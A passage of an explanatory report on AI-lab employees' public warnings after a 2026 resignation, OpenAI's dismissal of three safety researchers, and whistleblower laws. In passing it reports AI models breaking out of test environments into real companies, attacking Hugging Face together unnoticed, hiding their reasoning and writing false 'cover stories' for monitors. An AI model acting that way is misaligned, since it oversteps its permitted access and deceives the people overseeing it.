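Hubinger's reply is the hardest to classify. The Next Web points out that it was not a leak, since the person responsible for the work was openly describing its state. It still gave outsiders new information, because a legislator might have assumed that a company building towards superintelligence had a plan for controlling it, and the head of the relevant research said it didn't. Hubinger did not describe the research that had fallen short or the decisions Anthropic had made as a result, so a regulator would have needed much more detail before it could act.

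The internal chat, if the reports about it are right, is the only likely leak on the list. Messages between colleagues can show whether staff say the same things in private as in public, the subject of Coxon's most interesting claim. They are much less useful for judging whether a particular model is safe.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether internal reports increased. Some of Coxon's colleagues may have gone to a manager or the board that week, and others may have decided that a post on X was more useful than a complaint. Public statements don't show which of these happened.

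### The warnings that came before

More than a thousand people at frontier companies had already signed a letter in July, before Coxon resigned, asking the US government to support tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, the use of AI systems to build better ones. They included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Inquirer counts more than 1,100 signatories, Nolan more than 1,300 and The Next Web roughly 1,400.

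The letter requested a policy and disclosed no new facts about any company. Signing it was also safer than what Hubinger did, because a person who signs alongside a thousand colleagues is hard to single out, whereas Hubinger put his own name to an estimate that his employer's industry might kill everyone. Still, the letter shows that many staff were willing to tell outsiders they wanted a way to slow down, two months before Coxon gave them a reason to do so.

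Many of them had also just seen AI systems do what safety researchers had warned about. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July worked together, and their developers failed to notice. Anthropic's models compromised at least three organisations, and Meta had a similar incident. Axios covered the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and Fortune covered the staff letter on 29 July, so the attack may have encouraged people to sign.

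In the days before Coxon's post, senior people at OpenAI had begun to express doubts publicly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on the Sunday that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once a person takes the stakes seriously. On the Tuesday, about six and a half hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, wondered publicly for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Clark wasn't sure, but wanted the industry to work out what pace would be successful.

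Employees had also been talking to reporters for some time. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) says its journalists spoke to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. The New York Times article that followed the resignation reportedly drew on about a dozen employees. These rough numbers come from different articles, but they don't suggest that many more people were talking to the press after the resignation than before it.

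Two other announcements came at almost the same time as Coxon's post. That Tuesday, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model at the time. On Wednesday, Anthropic said it had hired METR to investigate its models' break-ins. Employees who spoke later that week could have been reacting to either announcement.

### What the timing supports

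The worry and the public warnings clearly began before the resignation, which came after the letter and the warnings from Pachocki and Clark. Isaac (2026), in *Cómo los empleados dentro de Anthropic y OpenAI vienen alertando*, says employees were the first to express concern publicly, before the companies' chief executives.

The resignation affected at least when Hubinger and Marks spoke and what they chose to confirm. Hubinger replied within an hour and a half, mentioning Coxon by name, and Marks wrote a thread in response to him. Neither would have posted those words that night without the resignation.

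The resignation may have had little effect on whether colleagues spoke publicly, at least in Hubinger's case. Newton notes that Hubinger had given similar warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger guessed that an AI system that thought it could kill us would do so. His audience grew in September, when his reply alone received 41 million views.

Marks, Thomas and Steele are better examples of people who might otherwise have kept quiet, because the news coverage doesn't mention any similar public statements by them before September. But in the same thread, Marks gave another reason for concern, which was that models had "hacked their way out" of test environments and into real companies without being asked. He might have written something similar after the next incident even if Coxon had stayed.

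Hubinger replied before Coxon's post had received most of its attention, and his reply probably helped to attract it. Newton, having seen people leave Anthropic over safety before, was not very impressed by the post at first, but describes Hubinger's reply as a boost from a more surprising source. According to Fortune (2026), the quick agreement from Anthropic's head of alignment made the warning seem more serious. The writer Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation.

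An employee who stays can make a departing colleague more credible, and the reverse is also true. Readers can dismiss one former employee as disgruntled, but it is harder to dismiss a current research leader who says the former employee is right, because the leader has up-to-date knowledge and a job to lose. The hundred-million-view reaction was therefore partly a reaction to the colleagues who stayed.

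People who spoke later had more reason to feel safe than Hubinger did. By the time Thomas posted on Wednesday afternoon, two colleagues had publicly agreed with Coxon. If there was a chain reaction like the one in the Larch example, Hubinger's post may have mattered more than the resignation itself. Testing this would require asking the later speakers what persuaded them, and no one has published such a survey.

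Almost all of the visible response consisted of warnings rather than disclosures. This is fairly good evidence that a resignation can prompt warnings from the people who stay, but weak evidence that it makes them disclose more about how their company tests its models or handles incidents.

### Legislators and reporters

Coxon's resignation brought more questions from outside. On 13 September he appeared on national television in an ABC News interview, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), which introduced him as a former safety researcher, although he had worked on pretraining. A House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that Congress should act "with urgency". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

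However, some legislators had already been asking questions for a month. On 10 August, a group of House members wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to demand open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, citing the hacking incidents as their reason (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence was probably not a response to Coxon either, since the Inquirer had already called it recent the day after the post. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation became public two days after the resignation, but it was about the Hugging Face attack.

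Julie Menin, Speaker of the New York City Council, is a clearer example of an official trying to turn the attention into disclosures. Before a council hearing on 5 October, she encouraged current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). An invitation like this means worried employees don't have to find a sympathetic official first, but it does not by itself protect them from dismissal.

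Everyone Chen lists as a whistleblower at the hearing had already left their company. Coxon appeared with Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo. The current employees on the witness list, such as Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, represented their companies. Some staff may have contacted the council confidentially, but nobody has announced it.

Coxon told the council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI systems, which could end in human extinction. He also said the companies had a start-up mindset of moving fast and fixing things later, which might work for a photo-sharing app but not for AI (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). These remarks were again warnings and gave the council no specific decision to investigate.

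The company witnesses' testimony may have been more useful to the council. Stan (2026), in *More likely than not that humanity loses control*, reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk from their systems. Legislators had a reason to ask for a number because former employees had offered their own. A former employee with no documents can still help produce new information if the warning leads to a hearing where companies have to answer questions.

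The hearing had other causes too. Chen reports that it followed a string of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies. It also came a few days after news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers.

### Why the February resignations drew less response

Newton recalls that Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 caused "a minor stir". No senior colleague is known to have endorsed Sharma's letter as Hubinger endorsed Coxon's post. Some may have agreed publicly without the press noticing, since reporters had much less reason to look for replies to a letter with about a million views.

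Sharma's knowledge and position cannot explain the difference in how colleagues reacted. He had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, while Coxon had been at the company for only four months and did not work on safety. If colleagues were responding only to the loss of someone well informed, Sharma's departure in February should have drawn the bigger reaction.

The content of the two statements may explain some of it. In a letter about wisdom and values, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril but, as Entrepreneur notes, did not specify why he was leaving, so colleagues had little to confirm or deny. Coxon made a claim about what people inside the companies believed, which any of them could answer from their own experience. Hubinger began by saying that Coxon was correct.

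Circumstances had also changed between February and September. Staff had seen the Hugging Face attack, and more than a thousand of them had signed a letter about slowing down. AI had become a central issue in the midterm elections because of data centres, electricity bills and jobs. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so reporters and investors were paying close attention to anything its employees said.

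The comparison shows that a public resignation over safety is not enough to make colleagues speak up in large numbers. It can't show whether Coxon's clearer message or the events of the summer led more of them to do so, because both changed between the two cases. A vague letter in September, or a blunt one in February, would have helped separate the two explanations. Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI in February doesn't help, because she objected to advertising.

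### Doubts about the warnings

Critics have long accused AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products to make them seem more powerful. Talk of extinction might raise a company's valuation, or lead to regulation that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. Newton accepts that it is reasonable to accuse the companies of this, and adds that they may be shifting blame.

Coxon wrote in the original post that it was "not a marketing stunt", and then told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. That is a good answer to the charge that he was promoting the company, since he could have stayed two more months and collected some shares first. Mills contrasts him with earlier leavers, who had worked for years and had presumably received their shares.

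His remaining shares in OpenAI make the answer less complete, because they could have given him a reason to hurt Anthropic shortly before it sold shares to the public. But he accused OpenAI of recklessness in the same post, which was unlikely to increase the value of his own shares, and he thought its staff took the stakes less seriously than Anthropic's did. He may also have gained influence and fame, though he could hardly have predicted how much, because many earlier warnings had attracted little interest.

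The marketing theory is harder to rule out for people who stayed, because they may still own shares in the companies they criticise. Thomas offered to give up all of that equity for a 1% better chance of getting "out of this situation alive", but nobody can test a promise like that. The reaction in Washington is better evidence against the theory, because a warning that could delay a company's stock market listing would be risky advertising. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's share sale must be paused until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims.

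Other critics accepted that the staff were sincere but thought they were mistaken. The AI researcher Gary Marcus considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic way AI would kill all humans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" and trusted the market, cooperation between companies and work with government to limit the harm. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

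Outsiders also can't easily check who is right. The Next Web notes that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was a personal estimate of an unprecedented event. Axios called the warnings impossible to validate, but still thought it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Its argument would be stronger if those people had explained what they saw. Coxon told Mills that models often realise they are being tested and think about it. That observation is specific and worrying, but he gave no figures or examples that testers elsewhere could compare with their own.

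The number of people who agreed with Coxon can also be misleading. CNN found dozens of public supporters in the industry, but not through a survey. Employees who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post about it, and reporters had less reason to quote people who were simply carrying on with their work. A researcher who had recently left one company told CNN that a majority of people in this community would accept some chance of AI killing everyone. That could well be true, but accepting some chance is a much weaker position than Coxon's, and it doesn't show how many of those people would report a problem if they found one.

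## How companies respond, and whether dismissals silence staff

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger posted publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He kept his job, and Mills still described him as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. About three weeks after his post, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Staff at either company could conclude that they may voice alarming opinions but should be careful about sharing information with outsiders. A company's reactions can therefore affect what its employees say as well as how often they speak up.

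### What an employer can do

After a resignation or a leak, a company may let fewer people see sensitive material. Suppose Larch cuts the number of testers who may open the logs of failed tests from five to two. If each tester has a 40% chance of reporting a fault internally, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it falls from about 92% to 64%. The chance falls even if nobody at Larch becomes more afraid, because fewer people know about the fault. A leak is also easier to trace with only two suspects, which gives both testers a reason to be more cautious.

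The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had cut the number of employees who could see its most sensitive work. People on one secret project had to check that a colleague was also on it before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI reportedly feared foreign spying, but restricting access also reduces the number of potential whistleblowers.

Leak investigations deter leaks mainly by making staff think they are more likely to be caught. Suppose a tester would lose $2 million in shares if Larch dismissed her. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that Larch would identify her as the source of a leak, her expected loss from leaking is $40,000. If investigators start going through messages and she raises her estimate to 10%, it rises to $200,000. She may also avoid conversations that Larch allows, because investigators could read and misinterpret them.

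A public rebuttal doesn't put anyone's job at risk, but it can backfire. In 2024, Sam Altman denied knowing about the equity threat in OpenAI's exit documents, but former employees produced papers he had signed. An accurate denial may reassure worried colleagues, but people who know that a denial is misleading have a new reason to speak.

Companies can also ask staff to report more concerns internally, as OpenAI did when it revised its policy in January 2026. This should increase reports if employees can see that earlier ones had an effect. Larch could, for example, tell its staff what it did about the last five complaints, without giving names. If it had recently dismissed someone who complained, a new hotline would probably persuade very few employees to come forward.

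### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records for six days. Critics thought the groups had too little time and access.

The three researchers described their jobs in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He had also helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and find out why the written reasoning of its newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured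 arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined "pacing", the central term in the July letter on automated AI development, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later each of the three gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
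- Balesni told NPR's readers nothing directly, since none of the three gave the broadcaster an interview, but he wrote on X that OpenAI had accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.
- Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she said that its IT staff had failed to remove the access when she asked. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. She said she clicked on a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

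Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, and published it on 8 October. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They said that the internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed while Korbak worked on it, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood. They also wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed, worked with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

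In the letter, the three also responded to rumours inside the company. On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra. The three said they were not its source and did not know who was, and that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit models that people cannot monitor. They had also heard that colleagues suspected them over a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never put that accusation to them.

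The dismissed employees asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors in the company, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups. Granting the last request would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because clearer rules would make accidental breaches and unfair accusations less likely.

### OpenAI's explanation

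OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement quoted by CBS News, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. If so, the reason Korbak says he heard may have been only part of the company's case.

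The company also gave NPR an internal memo from an unnamed research leader, who said OpenAI strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote. OpenAI said it had shared the memo with staff on Wednesday, the day before the researchers published their letter. So its leaders had already seen the recommendations and were telling staff that the disagreement was about conduct.

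Constantin (2026) later wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, and that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

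Disappearing messages are weak evidence of wrongdoing. People use them to hide leaks, but also out of habit or because they don't trust their employer. Ilya Sutskever sent a complaint to OpenAI's own directors in a self-deleting email. But a company that learns of such messages during a leak inquiry has good reason to worry, since it can no longer find out what its employee sent. The deletion can also hurt the researchers, because the missing messages might have cleared them.

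Both sides could also be describing the same documents honestly. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in the inquiry concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies about which kinds of model architecture to avoid, which is hard to negotiate without discussing architectures. He might have thought he had removed everything sensitive from a document that OpenAI's investigators still believed contained a trade secret.

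OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it believes the three shared, who received it, or which rules they broke. It may have good reasons, since describing a leaked design could reveal more of it, and accusing former employees in detail could lead to a lawsuit. But Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with its concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't because he thought its stated reason was a pretext.

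Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats, in a letter dated 29 October, asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

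The letter, led by Greg Casar, called the three dismissed researchers "apparent whistleblowers", although they deny disclosing anything confidential. Casar had already described the dismissals as outrageous at the start of October, before any of the three had given their account. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI withheld judgment. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right.

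Critics also saw a contradiction in OpenAI's behaviour. Altman had said on 12 September that giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees was a great idea. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. This argument is slightly hasty, because a company can welcome evaluators and still decide what they see, just as a bank can cooperate with an auditor and dismiss a clerk who sends the auditor customers' passwords. The argument would be much stronger if records showed that the three people dismissed had shared only what METR and Redwood needed for the work OpenAI had asked them to do.

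### Earlier dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo about what he saw as OpenAI's very poor security. After a major security incident, he shared it with board members, and the company reprimanded him for it. He believed that OpenAI then looked for a reason to dismiss him. He had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter calling for the board to resign.

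The alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which Aschenbrenner said he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said that he had first checked it for sensitive material and that OpenAI staff often shared ideas this way. He also told Patel that the company had said he would have received just a warning if he had not written the security memo.

thezvi cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's version, and that OpenAI had not answered it after more than a week. The company did respond in July. It told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. The two accounts contradict each other on the main point, and nobody has published a document that settles it.

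In both this case and the 2026 one, a safety researcher shared written work with outside experts, said he had removed anything sensitive, and believed that the company's customs allowed it. OpenAI called it a breach of its rules both times. This could mean that OpenAI uses its information rules against people who cause trouble. It could also mean that safety researchers break those rules more often than their colleagues do, since many come from universities and nonprofits where people exchange drafts freely.

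Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal gives staff a different reason to be nervous, because OpenAI's stated ground was discrimination, not mishandling information. She called the charge "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The case bears on whether it is safe to disagree about a product only if staff believe her, and then even following the information rules perfectly would not protect them.

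The best-known similar case at another company involved Google's AI ethics team. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compares it with the later departures from OpenAI. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. More than two thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and said she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

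Gebru's colleagues did not fall silent. But signing a letter with two thousand others is much safer than gathering evidence alone, and Mitchell's dismissal may have discouraged staff from gathering evidence more than from signing letters. The letter also protested Google's treatment of one of its researchers, so it doesn't show whether staff became more or less willing to report problems with Google's models.

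### What a dismissal tells the people who stay

When Ana resigns from Larch over the cancelled tests, her colleagues learn how seriously she takes the problem, because she gave up her job. If Larch dismisses her instead, they learn little about how worried she was and have to work out what the company will punish, usually without knowing exactly what she did.

They may become much more afraid even if they think she probably broke the rules. Suppose a tester believes there is a 10% chance that Larch punishes people for raising concerns. The tester also thinks that a company like that would have a 30% chance of dismissing an outspoken colleague such as Ana in a given year, while a fair company would have a 5% chance of dismissing her for real misconduct. After Ana's dismissal, the tester should put the chance that Larch punishes people for speaking at 40%:

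(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.03 ÷ 0.075 = 0.40

The tester still thinks misconduct is the more likely explanation, but the fear of punishment is now four times as strong. Larch could reduce that fear by showing staff good evidence against Ana. If it says only that she broke a policy, the tester has little reason to change the estimate, since an unfair company would say the same. For the same reason, OpenAI's silence about the details may make staff less willing to speak, even if its decision was correct. This is called a chilling effect, and a company can cause one without intending to.

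Unclear rules make the effect larger. Suppose Larch's testers have ten kinds of conversation with outside evaluators. The rules plainly allow five, forbid two and leave three uncertain. If Larch dismisses someone over one of the uncertain kinds and doesn't say which, careful testers will avoid all three. Some will also avoid conversations that Larch allows, because it is easier not to send an email than to defend having sent it. Korbak and colleagues described something similar when they wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

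Dismissals also remove different people than resignations do. A leak inquiry tends to find people who talk to outsiders a lot, whether or not they are the most worried. By dismissing Korbak, OpenAI removed the person METR had relied on for technical answers about the Hugging Face attack. His replacement would have to learn the details and would know that he had been dismissed.

Dismissed employees may be more willing to speak in public than others who leave, because they have reputations to defend. Korbak, Wang and Balesni all published statements within about a week of the news. But they wrote mostly about how OpenAI had treated them and revealed little new about its models. Readers can also write off their warnings as resentment more easily than those of Jacob Coxon, who chose to leave.

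The evidence that the October dismissals frightened OpenAI's staff comes mostly from the people it dismissed, who could no longer observe the office and had an interest in showing that the company had done harm. According to NPR, Wang wrote that they were hearing about "vague rumors" that people inside were spreading to discredit them. That supports their claim that the atmosphere had become unpleasant, but it also suggests that some employees were still willing to talk to three people whom OpenAI had just accused of mishandling its secrets.

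Forlini also describes debate inside OpenAI over the dismissals, so staff had not stopped discussing the subject altogether. The dismissals might still have had a chilling effect that would not appear in news reports. A researcher might answer METR's questions more briefly, or a tester might drop a worry after one conversation with a manager. OpenAI could check its own records for such changes, for example by comparing how many concerns staff raised in the three months before and after the dismissals, but it has not published such figures.

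### Whether staff stopped talking to reporters

OpenAI employees were talking to the press before October. The Information's article on Astra appeared a month before the dismissals. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quoted an anonymous OpenAI staffer who had told Time magazine that incidents related to the Hugging Face attack had "been happening for a while" internally. The senator then asked OpenAI for a list of the incidents.

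On 24 November, less than eight weeks after the dismissals became public, Mills published the Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said that many employees doubted whether their companies' strongest models could ever be released safely. They also said that some of these models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, and that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

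These claims are about unreleased systems, so they go further than the public warnings of September. If employees passed them on without permission, they were leaks. But they are hard to use because the article gives no test results and doesn't identify which company's model did what. An evaluator would want to know how often a model wrote a cover story, in what kind of test, and how the researchers could tell it was false.

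The report shows that people were still disclosing information after the dismissals, at least across the two companies together, but it cannot show whether their number had risen or fallen. Some of the sources worked outside both companies, and Mills does not say how many of the others worked at OpenAI. If OpenAI's staff had disclosed much less while Anthropic's disclosed more, the total could have stayed the same.

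The number of sources in an article also depends on how hard the reporter worked. Suppose a journalist contacted 60 employees in September and 24 agreed to talk. If the dismissals then halved the share who would talk, the journalist could still find 24 in November by contacting 120, and readers would see "two dozen sources" both times. Nobody has published how many people refused to talk to Axios in either month.

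Even a reliable count of leaks would not isolate the effect of the dismissals. The companies' models had improved a great deal by November, and Mills reports that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers. Employees had more to worry about, and more reporters were asking them about it. Leaks could have risen for those reasons even if employees were more afraid of losing their jobs than before.

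Staff may also now be talking anonymously to reporters about concerns they would once have raised internally. An internal report usually reveals an employee's name, or enough detail to guess it, to people who can end their career, while a reporter can promise to keep the name secret. An employee who no longer trusts managers may therefore feel safer talking to a reporter, even during a leak investigation, and may also think it more likely to have an effect. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which would give those employees little reason to report concerns to them.

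One episode at OpenAI shows how a concern can reach the press after an internal warning fails. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter that Constantin describes, which relies on New York Times reporting. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. Someone must have told the newspaper about the warnings, though not necessarily either of the two employees.

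Employees were still advocating internally in November, however, since the debates that Mills's sources described were continuing inside both companies. Some may well have made the same arguments to their managers and to reporters in the same week.

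## Which laws and reporting channels serve stayers and leavers

Whistleblower laws can affect who leaves an AI company as well as what they disclose afterwards. Employees who can safely report a skipped safety test to a state agency have less reason to resign over it. Those who can't may leave before speaking out, and may then find that the law protects only current employees.

Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit terms, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The paper adds that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help in 2024 because the risks that staff feared were still legal. Legislators have since tried to close that gap, with uneven results.

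### What each law covers

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how they manage catastrophic risks.

Any employee in California may report a breach of SB 53 to the authorities, because the state's general whistleblower law already protects reports of lawbreaking. Only "covered employees" may also report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many people this definition covers, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A court could read it to include everyone who works on information security, or only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic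 risks.

Contractors belong to neither group, although AI companies often hire them to test models. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the law had included them. The senator who sponsored the bill later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include the public or the press, although Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as protecting employees who warn the public.

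If a company dismisses someone who made a protected report, the employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees because they can rarely prove what an executive was thinking. But the penalties are weaker, since LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at only $10,000, while a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of $1 million. An employee can also sue for damages, which may worry a large company more than the fine.

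New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, does not protect whistleblowers. The version the governor signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's Attorney General. Legislators removed that section in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

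New York employees can still use the state's general law, Labor Law Section 740, which is in some ways better than California's. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the text. The law covers former employees and individual contractors, and they may report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. They usually have to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, but may skip that step if, for example, they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and will not act.

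New York's Section 740 protects employees who give information to a public body holding a hearing, even if they haven't first told a supervisor. It counts elected local bodies as public bodies, so it may have helped people who wanted to answer the New York City Council's invitation to AI whistleblowers in the autumn of 2026. But someone employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on it.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of California's wording and protects the same narrow group of covered employees. The act gives them no right to sue under it, but it amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith.

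That general law is fairly strong. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, it has protected reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025, and it covers contractors who work under a company's direction. It also forbids employers to retaliate by interfering with a former employee's new job. An employee who wins in court can get the job back, with lost pay and up to $20,000 in damages and penalties.

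Other parts of the Illinois Whistleblower Act list who may receive a report, but the amendment's new sentence about AI names no recipient. A court might conclude that the sentence protects an employee who tells a journalist about a violation, or it might assume that the usual list applies. SB 315 also exempts covered employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but it refers to the wrong section, probably by mistake, which could add to a cautious employee's worries.

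The European Union protects more kinds of people than any of these states. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and trainees, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI regrets that California left out relatives, because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. People may report to their company or go straight to the authorities. They may go public only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

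The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with officials. Employees anywhere in the world can submit reports, but the EU's whistleblower directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably not stop a company from dismissing someone in California for reporting.

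In the United States, a Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect leavers most clearly. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, Congress and managers, among others, but not to journalists. An employee who wins a case would get double back pay, and no contract could take away these rights or require arbitration first.

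Six senators introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, as the U.S. Senate's record shows, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups later wrote to that committee's chairman in support. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

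| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, with the state's general law | Risk staff for dangers; all employees for violations; no contractors; no mention of former employees | Catastrophic dangers; violations of law | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, colleague who can investigate; other agencies for violations | Damages, legal fees, court orders |
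| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | – | – | – |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisor, then public bodies | Job back, lost pay, penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Risk staff | Catastrophic dangers; violations of SB 315 | As in California, plus the state emergency agency | No right to sue under the act |
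| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees and some contractors; bars interference with former employees' new jobs | Violations; substantial and specific dangers | Government agencies, supervisors, board members | Job back, lost pay, up to $20,000 more |
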